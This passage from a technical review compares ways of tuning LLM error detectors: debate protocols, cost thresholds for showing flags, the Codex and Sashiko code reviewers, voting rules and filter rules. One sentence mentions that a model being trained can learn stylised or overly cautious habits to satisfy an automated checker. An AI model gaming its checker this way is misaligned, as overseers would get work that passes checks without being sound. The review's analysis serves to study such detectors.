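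Competitive debate cut recall sharply for both pairs. Working alone on the maths problems, GPT-4o mini caught 85 of the 87 errors and Llama caught 86, so they must have had at least 84 in common. After competitive debate, the judge flagged only 57 of the 87. If the models entered the debate with the verdicts they had given alone, the judge missed at least 27 errors that both had already found. This probably happened because competitive debate assigns the models opposite sides even when they agree.

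In the debate transcripts, Chen and colleagues found debaters misstating the requirements of the task, making overconfident claims and shifting attention to side issues, all of which could persuade a judge to drop a correct flag. Stronger debaters can reduce recall further. When GPT-4o mini debated DeepSeek-R1 and also judged the debate, recall fell to 34% on maths problems and 11% on answerable questions, far below what either model achieved alone.

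The effect also depended on the judge. When Llama replaced GPT-4o mini as judge, with the same two debaters, recall under competitive debate was 98% on maths problems and 70% on answerable questions, almost the same as Llama's recall without debate.

Consensus debate also did badly. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which it only matched the average performance of its members. Their own test with GPT-4o mini and Llama matched this only on maths problems, where debate's F2 of 89.6 fell between the two models' scores. On fact-checking and answerable questions, debate scored below both models. A strong model can do worse in debate by accepting a weaker model's mistakes.

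Collaborative debate had the highest F2 scores. GPT-4o mini and Llama reached the top average, 86.3, by flagging nearly every answer, though flagging every answer would have scored higher. On maths problems, their collaborative debate flagged 135 of the 140 answers, including 48 of the 53 correct ones. Its recall was 9 percentage points higher than its false-positive rate on maths problems and 10 points higher on answerable questions, compared with 15 and 13 points for competitive debate. A detector that flagged answers at random would have no gap between the two rates. So for this pair, the lead in F2 came mostly from flagging more answers.

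The two reasoning models provide better evidence for collaboration. On maths problems, their collaborative debate caught 82 errors with 17 false flags, while QwQ-32B alone caught 76 with 17 and DeepSeek-R1 alone caught 74 with 15. On answerable questions, the debate caught at least 11 more errors than either model alone but raised three or four more false flags. The pair's average F1 of 80.0 was the highest of any pair and above the 77 that flagging everything would score. But its average F2 was 81.3, lower than that of the pair that flagged nearly everything, so a team choosing by F2 would have picked that pair instead.

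The benefit of collaborative debate seems to come from changing the debaters' goal and from using different models. The collaborative prompt also requires exact quotations that a program can check, a statement of how the argument might be wrong, and a confidence score, but removing all three lowered the average F2 only from 86.3 to 85.6. When Chen and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o mini collaborate, the average F2 was 80.9, compared with 82.2 for one copy working alone.

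### The argument that competition cannot help the judge

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument against competitive debate. Before the debate, the judge has the two models' first answers and their reasoning. Let *R*₀ be the lowest error rate that a perfect judge could reach from these alone. The debaters, whose only objective is to win, then send messages.

The judge can always ignore the messages, so its error rate never has to exceed *R*₀, the rate without a debate. If the debaters can make equally convincing cases whichever side is true, their messages carry no information about the truth, so the judge can't get below *R*₀ either. The lowest error rate the judge can guarantee is therefore exactly *R*₀. Chen and colleagues compare this to the "babbling equilibrium" in economic theory, where the speaker can say anything without penalty, the speaker and listener want different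 things, and the listener learns nothing.

The second step is the weak point because the proof puts no limit on the debaters' skill and treats their messages as uninformative when both argue as well as they can. Real debaters may find the truth easier to defend, especially if the judge can check their claims. Khan and colleagues (2024), whom Chen and colleagues cite, found that models tend to be more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer.

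The result also can't explain the drop in recall, because a perfect judge would lose nothing by hearing a debate. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to imperfect judges who are swayed by debating skill. The result doesn't predict whether a bad debate will produce too many flags or too few, either.

The argument against consensus debate is that the models pass on only the points they agree on. Discarding their disagreements can't add information and may remove the most useful part.

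For collaborative debate, Chen and colleagues assume that the debaters try to tell the judge as much about the truth as possible. The judge can again ignore them, so its error rate need not exceed *R*₀, and useful messages can lower it. The assumption already contains much of the conclusion, since telling models to collaborate doesn't ensure that they will be informative. The comparison is also uneven, because the formulas use the worst outcome of competition and the best outcome of collaboration.

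Chen and colleagues also claim that any new information in the messages will lower the error rate, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being wrong, and the debate moves that to either 85% or 95%. The judge will flag the answer in both cases, so its error rate stays the same.

### A critic for flagged table cells

In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found a case where debate improved both precision and recall. They used 100 tables from MaTElDa, a benchmark of public data tables with planted errors such as typos and missing values. One model, the generator, listed suspect cells. A separate critic checked the list against the table and returned objections with evidence, and the generator revised the list. The debate ran for up to three rounds, without a judge.

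With Claude 4 Sonnet, average precision rose from 0.279 to 0.685 and average recall from 0.172 to 0.441. For every 100 wrong cells, that is roughly 17 true flags and 44 false ones before the debate, and 44 true flags and 20 false ones after it, so the total number of flags hardly changed. These counts are approximate because the published figures are averages over tables. F1 improved on 80 of the 100 tables and got worse on 11. The debate used about six times as many tokens.

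Parmar and colleagues attribute the gain to the critic removing false positives. Withdrawing flags cannot raise recall, so the generator must also have added correct flags during the debate. The paper's general description of the critic's prompt includes an instruction to find missed issues, which would explain the added flags if the prompt for table cells included it too.

Debate raised F1 from 0.191 for a single generator run to 0.465, while a majority vote over five generator runs scored 0.176. The critic did not need to be aggressive, since all six critic prompts raised F1 by 12 to 27 percentage points, including those that asked for neutral checking or constructive feedback.

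The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. In a second set of runs with Claude, the single model had an F1 of 0.301, compared with 0.191 in the first set, which left less room for improvement. On another benchmark, debate raised Claude's error-detection score only from 0.82 to 0.84, well within the margin of error. The gain also shrank to 10 percentage points on 15 tables with 10,000 rows each.

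Among the other models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1 each gained between 7 and 8 percentage points of F1 from debate. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's measured gain of 31 points came from output formatting. Working alone, it had scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because a program couldn't read its answers. Stricter formatting instructions raised its solo F1 from 0.078 to 0.374, and debate then added only 0.014.

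Parmar and colleagues propose a condition for when debate helps. Let *g* be the share of the generator's outputs that are right, *c* the chance that the critic judges an output correctly, and *r* the chance that the generator properly fixes an error once the critic has caught it. Debate should help when:

(1 − *g*) × *c* × *r* > *g* × (1 − *c*)

The left side is the share of outputs that debate corrects, and the right side is the share that it makes wrong. When the outputs are flags, a false one can be fixed by withdrawing it, so *r* is close to 1 and the condition becomes *c* > *g*. When fixes are harder, the critic must be more accurate. If 80% of the outputs are already right and half of the attempted fixes succeed, the critic must be right about 89% of the time.

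The condition explains why debate helps little when a detector is already accurate, but it is a poor test of whether the critic can tell true flags from false ones. Suppose 28% of the flags are true and the critic decides by tossing a coin. The condition is met, because 50% is more than 28%. But the critic would withdraw half of the true flags and half of the false ones, which would halve recall and leave precision unchanged. The condition treats this as an improvement because it gives the same weight to removing a false alarm and losing a real error.

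The main numerical test of the condition is also close to circular. Parmar and colleagues used the precision after debate, 0.685, as a stand-in for *c*, the critic's accuracy on table cells, and the precision before debate, 0.279, as *g*. Saying that *c* is greater than *g* is then the same as saying that precision went up. They report that the condition also fits 19 comparisons from other publications, but there they rated the critic's accuracy only as "high" or "low".

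### Why debate can push either way

Changing only the debate protocol can move the operating point a long way. Chen and colleagues kept the models and answers the same and switched from competitive to collaborative debate. For GPT-4o mini and Llama, the switch raised recall on answerable questions from 39% to 90% and the false-positive rate from 26% to 79%. Comparisons between the three studies are weaker evidence because their models and tasks also differ, so the explanations below are partly inference.

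One likely reason BLUEmed flagged too much and competitive debate too little is that only competitive debate always has a model argue against a flag. Both BLUEmed experts were told to find errors and not to default to "correct", so a flag was challenged only if they happened to disagree. In competitive debate, one model has to argue that there is no error, even if both models found one. A direct test would be to have one BLUEmed expert defend every note and count how many flags disappear.

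The burden of proof may add to the effect. A model that flags a note can point to a specific term and suggest a replacement, while a model that passes the note has nothing as concrete to offer. BLUEmed's judge picks the more convincing expert without seeing the note, which probably favours the expert who flags it. If the judge had to pass every note unless the evidence established an error, the same arguments should produce fewer flags, but the judge could also miss some real errors.

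Access to evidence affects whether the debaters can resolve a disagreement correctly. Parmar's critic could check every flagged cell against the table, whereas BLUEmed's experts had only their own medical knowledge when retrieval was off. Parmar and colleagues tested the role of evidence more directly on a different task, which was writing plans for cleaning data. They scored each plan by the share of its steps that referred to columns that actually exist:

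| Set-up with Claude 4 Sonnet | Score |
|---|---|
| Single model | 81% |
| Single model that checks its own plan by running code | 80% |
| Critic without code | 74% |
| Critic that can run code on the table | 82% |
| The same critic, with a generator that accepts only objections backed by data | 87% |

Running code removed the harm done by the critic, but there was a clear gain only when the generator also had to reject objections that weren't backed by data. Parmar and colleagues conclude that a separate critic is essential. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because they didn't give the single model the same rule.

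The number of flags also depends on the critic's role. A successful challenge to an existing flag removes it, while a search for missed errors adds new flags. The second role can add false alarms, as it did in the data-cleaning plans. An adversarial critic raised 23.5 objections per task, compared with 2.9 for a critic asked to verify facts. The generator accepted 95% of the adversarial critic's objections, and about half of the steps it then added had no basis in the data. Its precision in choosing columns to clean fell from 46% to 35%, while recall stayed at about 79%. The same generator-critic design reduced false alarms in table cells. A critic limited to challenging existing flags avoids the risk of adding false alarms but can't recover errors the detector missed.

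## Choosing between missed errors and false alarms

A flag is worth showing if the expected benefit of catching a real error outweighs the time people lose on false alarms. OpenAI applies this idea to the code reviewer in Codex. As Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), they want the reviewer's findings to score as high as possible on this expression:

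*P* × saving − checking − (1 − *P*) × false alarm

*P* is the probability that the flag is correct, and "saving" is what a real error would have cost if nobody had caught it. Someone has to check the flag whether or not it is right. "False alarm" is the further damage a wrong flag does, such as an unnecessary change to working code. A flag with a negative score does more harm than good. Solving for *P* gives the threshold above which a flag is worth showing:

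*P* > (checking + false alarm) / (saving + false alarm)

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a flag takes 5, and a false alarm costs another 10. The threshold is 15/70, or 21%, so it pays to show a flag that is almost four times as likely to be wrong as right. Other costs (all invented for illustration) give very different thresholds:

| Error | Saving | Checking | False alarm | Show the flag if *P* is above |
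|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in a code comment | 4 min | 5 min | 10 min | never |
| Ordinary bug | 60 min | 5 min | 10 min | 21% |
| Ordinary bug, harmless false alarms | 60 min | 5 min | 0 min | 8% |
| Severe bug | 600 min | 5 min | 10 min | 2.5% |

The typo is not worth flagging even if the detector is certain, because checking the flag takes more time than the typo would waste. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about correct comments on style.

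The threshold applies to each flag separately, and precision averaged over all flags can hide the ones that fall below the threshold. For an ordinary bug, a detector that is right half the time saves 20 minutes per flag on average. But if half of its flags have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 10% chance, each flag in the weaker half wastes 8 minutes on average. Tuning for F1 can instead hide flags that are worth showing. Lipton and colleagues' rule sets the threshold at half the best F1, so a detector with a best F1 of 70% would use a threshold of 35% and hide useful flags that have a 21% to 35% chance of being right.

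These calculations require calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the flags rated at 30% should be right. If only 15% are, checking each of those flags loses 4.5 minutes on average instead of saving 6. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) consider models' confidence scores poorly calibrated and use only a model's ranking of items. A ranking shows which flags to read first but not where to stop. A team without reliable scores can check a sample of each kind of flag by hand and use the share that is right as *P*.

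### Precision first in a deployed code reviewer

OpenAI gave up some recall to make its reviewer more precise. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers bypass slow or noisy tools, and so miss the errors those tools could have caught. The cost rule doesn't capture this well because it evaluates each flag separately, whereas a developer's trust depends on all the flags they have seen so far.

The model's instructions ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, and the stricter instructions gave higher precision and lower recall. A better model improved both. GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 also had access to the repository and extra scaffolding.

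Many earlier automated code reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. When GPT-5 worked this way with a default prompt, people who rated its reviews of recent open-source commits found that it caught many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI describes these two additions together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Training a model specifically for code review helped further.

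In deployment, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that Codex wrote alone. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

A changed line is an imperfect sign that the comment was correct. An author may accept a wrong comment because it sounds convincing, or because making the change is quicker than arguing. A commenter in *False positive identification rate* (2026), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, worried about such overly convincing false alarms, and about real errors being overlooked among the false ones. Codex also often helps authors make the change, and because the same underlying model writes the comments, it may repeat its own misreading. Conversely, an author may agree with a comment but leave a minor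 bug alone or fix it later. The true precision could therefore be higher or lower than 52.7%, and only an independent check of the comments would settle it.

OpenAI also varied how much computation the reviewer could use and tested it on bugs that people had already confirmed. Even a small amount of computation was enough to catch a large share of the serious bugs. Trębacz and colleagues add that more computation mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms. The test supports this second claim less well because it contains only known bugs and, as they acknowledge, can't be used to tell whether a new finding is right.

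### Where recall comes first

When no person has to read the flags, catching errors matters more than avoiding false alarms. While training models to write code, OpenAI uses automated checks designed to find as many mistakes as possible, and accepts that they are over-sensitive. Checking adds almost no burden in this setting. A false alarm withholds reward from one good answer, while a missed error rewards the model for faulty code. The checks can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what the developer wanted. But false alarms still do damage if they follow a pattern. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model can learn overly cautious or stylised habits to satisfy the checker, and they develop the deployed reviewer separately for this reason.

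Cleaning a dataset is similar if there is plenty of material to replace what the detector rejects. Cho and Lee built a set of test questions for systems that search financial reports, laws and patents. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, rejected unusable facts and then flawed questions. Eight researchers judged 480 of its decisions using the model's criteria.

| Stage | Flawed and rejected | Flawed but accepted | Sound but rejected | Sound and accepted | Precision | Recall |
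|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 69 | 8 | 51 | 112 | 58% | 90% |
| Questions | 61 | 12 | 59 | 108 | 51% | 84% |
| Both | 130 | 20 | 110 | 220 | 54% | 87% |

Almost half of the rejections were mistakes. Cho and Lee accept this because losing a good question does little harm, while keeping a flawed one makes the whole test less valid.

The reported missed-error rate of 4.2% is 20 out of all 480 items, but the model missed 13% of the 150 flawed items. The 13% depends on the sample, which contains equal numbers of accepted and rejected items. If the model normally rejected only one item in ten, and its rejections and acceptances were right as often as in the sample, it would miss 58% of the flawed items. For anyone using the dataset, the share of accepted items that were flawed, 8%, is more useful because it doesn't depend on how many items the model rejects.

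Low precision can also be acceptable when people check the flags, if they would otherwise have to search without any. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes criticisms of other models' answers. They ran it on ChatGPT training data that a human annotator had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside its critique, and in 24% of cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. About three in four flags did not lead people to a serious problem, but reviewing flagged answers still found serious problems four times as often as a second review without critiques. The critiques may have swayed some reviewers, which would exaggerate the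 difference.

Favoring recall is easiest to justify for severe errors. If catching a bug saves ten hours, a flag with a 3% chance of being right is worth five minutes of checking. But the detector also has to classify severity correctly. If it labels every flag severe, people will check ordinary bugs at a threshold meant for severe ones.

### A dispute among Linux developers

Linux kernel developers argued in public over how many false alarms they should have to accept. Gushchin (2026) announced an AI reviewer in March 2026 in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. It uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to read every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. Stoakes (2026), who helps maintain the kernel's memory-management code, thanked Gushchin in reply and said he would fix some bugs the reviewer had found in his patches.

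The argument began a few days later, in the discussion of a patch series by Stoakes (2026), *mm/huge_memory*. Andrew Morton, who merges the memory-management patches, said he would not apply a series until its authors had resolved or convincingly refuted every question from Sashiko. Stoakes objected that in his experience about half of its points were wrong or irrelevant, that they took a long time to decode, and that the tool could keep producing them indefinitely. Morton replied that a 50% hit rate easily justified the time, and that merging less code with fewer bugs was a good trade. In April, in a thread on *khugepaged: mTHP support*, Morton (2026) wrote that he would be happy with "a lot less than 50%".

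Using the figures for an ordinary bug, Morton is right about the average, since a flag with a 50% chance of being correct saves 20 minutes. But everyone who uses Linux benefits from a bug caught early, while a small group of authors and maintainers spends time checking the flags. Stoakes counted 229 patches, 17% of the 1,358 merged since version 6.15, that no sub-maintainer had written or approved. If checking false alarms takes time away from reviewing such patches, the harm is greater than the minutes lost. Mike Rapoport, another maintainer, added that if slowing down for Sashiko was worthwhile, so was slowing down for human review.

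The two sides also measured the hit rate differently. Morton went through his own emails that mentioned Sashiko and found 22 where the author replied that the patch needed changes and 2 where the author said it did not. Another 10 to 15 had no reply yet, and a few led to changes in other code. If none of the unanswered patches needed changes, the share that did would fall from 92% to about 50–60%. Morton also counted whole reviews, and a review can contain one correct finding and several wrong ones. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) gives Morton's hit rate as about 60% and reports that Stoakes raised the same objection. If each review has two findings that are independently right or wrong, a 60% chance that at least one is right means each finding has a 37% chance of being right.

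The same analysis sorted 466 findings by matching phrases in the reviews, without checking whether the findings were correct. About 9% concerned older bugs that the patch had not introduced. These were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average. Even when such a finding is correct, it gives the patch's author work on somebody else's bug, though it can be valuable to the project. In May, Morton (2026) replied to a set of patches called *userfaultfd/pagemap: pre-existing fixes*, which repaired six older bugs that Sashiko had flagged while reviewing a new feature.

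As a compromise, Gushchin proposed requiring an answer only to critical and high-severity concerns. He thought it unreasonable to demand one for every point a language model raises, especially since its output can change from run to run. His proposal amounts to using a separate threshold for each level of severity, and it works only if Sashiko's severity ratings are reliable.

Readers commenting on LWN's article about the dispute, *The role of LLMs in patch review*, argued over whether false alarms have any value. In mirabilos's (2026) thread *Everyone insane or what?*, a commenter called pm215 wrote that a human reviewer who raises a false alarm at least learns something from the answer, whereas false alarms from a tool are "pure loss". Another, pbonzini, replied that a false alarm can show where the code needs an explanatory comment. A third argued that language models mostly raise false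 alarms about tricky code, which deserves a comment anyway. Matthew Brost, replying in Morton's April thread, put Sashiko's hit rate on graphics code at about 50% and said that even its false alarms helped people question their assumptions. In *Neat*, calvinowens (2026) found rejecting false alarms productive but could see why someone short of time would not.

In terms of the cost rule, these developers disagree about how much harm a false alarm does beyond the time spent checking it. If it does no further harm, the threshold for an ordinary bug falls from 21% to 8%. If it prompts a code comment worth 2 minutes, the threshold falls to 5%. So a flag can be worth showing even when a false alarm has no benefit, and a small benefit from false alarms doesn't justify showing every flag.

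Loss of trust could matter more. pm215 summarised an older article in which the developers of Coverity, a traditional code analyser, said they aimed for fewer than 20% false reports, considered anything above 30% definitely bad, and had found that a few bad reports at the start could make people reject the tool. Their target means a precision above 80%. The cost rule would give a threshold that high for an ordinary bug only if each false alarm did 215 minutes of damage. That is implausible for one wasted check, but less so if a few false alarms lead a whole team to stop reading the reports. (Coverity's limit is also an average over all reports, while the threshold applies to the least certain flag.) In reply, pbonzini argued that people can tolerate more false alarms from a tool that looks up related code and understands variable names. pm215 disagreed, because a bogus report takes the same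 time to dismiss whichever tool produced it.

### Controls on a single detector

Changing the instructions is the easiest way to move the operating point because it requires no access to the model's internals. OpenAI lets teams set their own balance in a file of guidelines stored with the code. But Jin and Chen's experiments showed that the effect of rewording is hard to predict, so a team needs to remeasure recall and false alarms after each change. Guidelines can also go out of date. In a session description for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, the maintainer of two of the guides that Sashiko uses reports that they catch real bugs, but that some of their claims were wrong from the start and others became wrong when the code changed.

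Token probabilities allow finer control. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and normally the most likely one decides the verdict. A program can instead flag an item whenever the probability of "error" exceeds, for example, 20%, even if "no error" is more likely. GenAudit, a 2024 tool that checks a model's text against a source document, used a threshold on token probabilities to catch more unsupported claims. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities. It may also work less well with models that reason at length first, because the verdict then mostly repeats the conclusion of that reasoning, and the probability of "error" can be close to 0 or 1 even when the conclusion is doubtful.

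CriticGPT used a search over possible critiques. The program forced the model to quote suspicious passages and comment on them, sampled 28 times per answer, and kept the critique with the highest total of:

quality score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

A second model, trained on human ratings of critiques, supplied the quality score. The length modifier is the amount added to that score for each passage the critique quotes. Suppose one critique has two quoted passages and a quality score of 1.0, while another has five and scores 0.4. The shorter one wins if the modifier is below 0.2, and the longer one wins if it is above. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings and found that more thorough critiques also contained more invented problems and nitpicks. A user can change this balance by adjusting the modifier, without retraining the model.

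CriticGPT's developers did not know which point on the curve was best. CriticGPT was meant to help people produce better training data, so finding the best point would have required collecting data and training a new model for every setting, which was too expensive. People working with CriticGPT did better than the model alone at any setting, making fewer false claims for the same thoroughness, largely because they deleted some of its comments. Their involvement improved discrimination, but it took time that would count as checking under the cost rule.

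### Combining several checks

Combining the verdicts of several checks is another way to adjust the balance between missed errors and false alarms. Suppose three checks each have 70% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, and make their mistakes independently. If one flag is enough, the group misses an error only when all three checks miss it, so recall rises to 1 − 0.3³ = 97%, but the false-positive rate also rises, to 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. If all three must flag the item, recall falls to 0.7³ = 34% and the false-positive rate to 0.2³ = 0.8%. The last two columns below give the hours saved or lost per 1,000 items when 10% contain an error, using the earlier figures for ordinary and severe bugs.

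| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Hours saved, ordinary bugs | Hours saved, severe bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 70% | 20% | 28% | 19 | 649 |
| Any of three flags | 97% | 49% | 18% | −21 | 855 |
| At least two flag | 78% | 10% | 46% | 48 | 754 |
| All three flag | 34% | 0.8% | 83% | 30 | 338 |

A majority vote is best for ordinary bugs, while the "any flags" rule, which reports a bug if at least one vote flags it, is best for severe ones. For ordinary bugs, "any flags" catches nearly all of them but still does worse than showing nothing.

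Real checks share many of their mistakes, especially when they are repeated runs of one model with the same prompt, because the runs lack the same knowledge and tend to misread the same passages. If three runs always agreed, every rule would give the same result as a single check. Errors also differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose three runs all catch the same 60% of the errors, and each run has a 25% chance of catching each of the others. Average recall is still 70%, but "any flags" raises it only to 83%, and a majority vote lowers it to 66% because most runs miss the harder errors.

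This fits the results for mathematical proofs in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Majority voting made almost no difference, whereas "pessimistic verification", which rejects a proof if any check finds a flaw, kept improving the combined score as the number of checks grew. In its simplest form, a model reads the whole proof several times. In the progressive form, it reads the whole proof once, then examines each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

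Huang and colleagues tested the progressive form with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, using up to seven checks per proof. (Like Jin and Chen, they treat correct work as the positive class, so their labels are reversed here.) Recall rose from 66% with a single check to 82%, and the false-positive rate rose from 8% to 15%. Seven independent checks, each with the single-check rates, would have caught nearly every flawed proof and rejected about 45% of the correct ones. The later checks looked at parts of a proof and were not exact repeats, but the difference still suggests that real checks are far from independent. Most of the change was movement along the ROC curve, since on the same bell-curve assumption as before, the separation between correct and flawed proofs grew only from about 1.8 standard deviations to 1.9.

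Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the correct-labelled proofs that each model had rejected:

| Model | Critical error found | Minor error found | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the stronger models, "any flags" lowers precision less than the benchmark scores suggest, but nearly all of the small Qwen model's objections were baseless. Huang and colleagues judged their own method's output and did not look for labelling mistakes among the proofs the models accepted, so the review can only make the method look better.

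The rule also suits a system that writes a proof, checks it and tries again, since a false alarm usually just leads to another attempt. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with twelve repeated checks per round, and 22 with progressive checks. Progressive checking also used about a quarter fewer tokens than repeated checking. In a similar test on other competition problems, however, false alarms sometimes led the system to change a correct solution into a wrong one.

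More runs don't always find more errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even when they kept every error reported across eight runs, the model missed roughly 40% of the known errors and reported several others per paper. Some of these additional reports may have been real errors that the papers' authors had not disclosed.

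Expert referees had identified 24 errors in 16 proofs of research-level problems, and a single run of GPT-5.5 found 54% of them. If the runs were independent, a second run would have raised recall to 79%. Barkallah and colleagues found that recall barely changed however many runs they added, although precision did change.

Making the checks less alike helped a little. Barkallah and colleagues had the model rewrite each proof as a set of short, self-contained steps and check each step separately. A single run then found 66% of the errors at 77% precision, compared with 76% precision before. Further runs raised recall to 71%, but with only 24 errors in total, that gain is roughly one error.

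Multiplying single-check rates is therefore a poor way to choose a voting rule. A team can instead run all its checks on a labelled sample, count the true and false flags under each voting rule, and put those counts into the cost rule. The share of items with errors in the sample should be realistic, or the team should reweight the counts to match a realistic share, because the best voting rule can change with it.

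## Writing rules against recurring false positives

A filter withdraws some of the flags that a detector has raised. Two numbers describe its effect. *Retention* (*s*) is the share of true flags that it keeps, and *pass-through* (*f*) is the share of false flags that it fails to remove. If the detector raised *T* true flags and *N* false ones, *sT* true flags and *fN* false ones remain. The odds that a flag is true therefore change from *T*/*N* to:

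(*s*/*f*) × (*T*/*N*)

Recall is multiplied by *s*. Since *s* can't exceed 1, a filter that only withdraws flags can never raise recall.

Suppose a detector raises 100 true flags and 400 false ones, for a precision of 20%. A filter that keeps 95% of the true flags and 40% of the false ones leaves 95 true flags and 160 false ones. Precision rises to 37%, and if recall was 80% before, it falls to 76%. A filter that withdraws flags at random keeps the same share of true and false flags, so it lowers recall without changing precision.

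The ratio *s*/*f* needed depends on how noisy the detector is. Raising precision from 20% to 50% takes a ratio of 4. The detector in this reference's first example, with 9 true flags and 99 false ones, needs a ratio of 11 to reach 50%. If its filter keeps 95% of the true flags, it can let through at most about 9% of the false ones.

The rule for showing a flag also applies to withdrawing one. The filter in the example withdraws 5 true flags and 240 false ones, so about 2% of the withdrawn flags are true. With the invented figures used earlier, a flag for an ordinary bug is worth showing if its chance of being true is above 21%, and one for a severe bug if it is above 2.5%. The filter saves about 55 hours if the bugs are ordinary but only about 10 if they are severe, because each of the five missed bugs would then take up ten hours.

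Small losses also add up across rules. If ten rules each remove a different 1% of the true flags, together they remove 10%.

### From a sample of false alarms to a rule

A team can derive rules in six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of flags and have people decide which are false. Keep the true ones as well.
2. Sort the false flags by cause and count each kind.
3. For the frequent kinds, write a condition that a program can check.
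4. Run each condition on the true flags in the sample, and narrow it if it withdraws any of them.
5. Fix the order in which the rules run.
6. Test the whole set on items that played no part in the earlier steps.

The sample doesn't have to be large. A cause behind 5% of all false alarms has about an 8% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50, but a cause that rare would hardly be worth a rule.

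Writing the condition is harder, because a common cause of false positives doesn't always have a recognisable feature. In the vulnerability study by Li and colleagues, the most common cause was harmless code mistaken for a security-relevant point. No short condition can catch these cases, because telling harmless code from dangerous code is the whole task of detection. A condition is easier to write for the multimedia project gpac, where a rule listing the functions that never return a null pointer could remove 76% of CodeQL's warnings.

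Some rules test facts about the flagged item, such as the file the flag points to or the function it names. Others search the detector's explanation for certain phrases. Phrase-based rules are easy to write, but a new model or prompt can change the detector's phrasing and therefore which flags the rule matches.

The order in which the rules run does not affect the result if every rule can only withdraw flags and tests only the original flag. In that case, the order affects only which rule is credited with withdrawing a flag. If a rule can restore a flag or depends on what an earlier rule did, changing the order can change the result.

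### How far mistakes cluster

Rules help only if a few kinds of mistake account for much of the total. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied radiology reports) tested this for a related problem in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). Their filters catch mistakes in a model's output, such as code that doesn't compile, so they are only indirect evidence about false flags.

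The PALLA method automates most of the six steps. A model first produces 50 to 500 outputs for a task. A compiler or another automatic checker separates good outputs from bad ones and, where it can, reports the kind of error. For each kind, GPT-5.4 mini reads good and bad examples and writes short Python functions meant to recognise the bad ones. A program then checks that each function catches bad outputs and doesn't flag good ones. If a function fails, PALLA sends it back to GPT-5.4 mini with the reason, and discards it if it still fails after a fixed number of attempts.

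The tests covered five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four tasks: writing functions in MLIR (a language used inside compilers), designing molecules, summarising dialogues without leaking private data, and writing TypeScript programs. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote MLIR, PALLA produced 20 filters that together caught 74% of its bad outputs, and the three most active caught 52%. One of the 20 only looks for three operators that don't exist, yet it flagged 35% of the bad outputs. Across all 20 model-task pairings, the three most active filters for each pairing caught a median of 37% of bad outputs.

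The one complete failure was Gemma 3 12B on TypeScript, where the three most active filters caught nothing. Gemma's programs compiled 95% of the time, which left only 25 bad examples to learn from. Rules will also work poorly for a detector that seldom raises false alarms, because there will be few examples to learn from.

Kim and colleagues also applied each model's filters to the bad outputs of the other models:

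| Task | Caught in the model's own bad outputs | Caught in other models' bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| MLIR functions | 69% | 24% |
| Molecules | 57% | 14% |
| Dialogue summaries | 83% | 68% |
| TypeScript programs | 69% | 65% |

The filters for summaries carried over well because every model's most common mistake was leaking a name. The models made different mistakes on MLIR and molecules, and most of the benefit disappeared there.

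The TypeScript figure looks better than it is. One filter, written for Qwen2.5 1.5B, rejects any output that begins with blank space. The rule is nearly harmless for that model because such outputs are almost always empty. But Gemma often puts a line break before a good program, so the filter catches Gemma's bad outputs only by rejecting most of its outputs, including good ones.

The same thing could happen to a rule against false flags. If a team replaces its detector and an old rule starts withdrawing more flags, the rule may be working better or it may be deleting true flags. The team can't tell which from the number of withdrawn flags, so it has to measure retention again.

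Kim and colleagues allow a filter to reject a few good outputs, provided these are a small share of all the model's outputs. Setting the tolerance this way is risky for flags. If only a fifth of the flags are true, a rule that wrongly withdraws 1% of all flags loses 5% of the true ones.

PALLA was run for three rounds because removing one mistake can bring out another. In the TypeScript outputs of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the first round reduced one syntax error from 260 of 500 samples to 7, while a different error rose from 23 to 51. The filters make the model generate a new output, which can contain a different error. A rule applied to a finished list of flags can't have this effect. But if a team moves the rule into the detector's prompt, the detector produces a new list, which may contain new kinds of false alarm.

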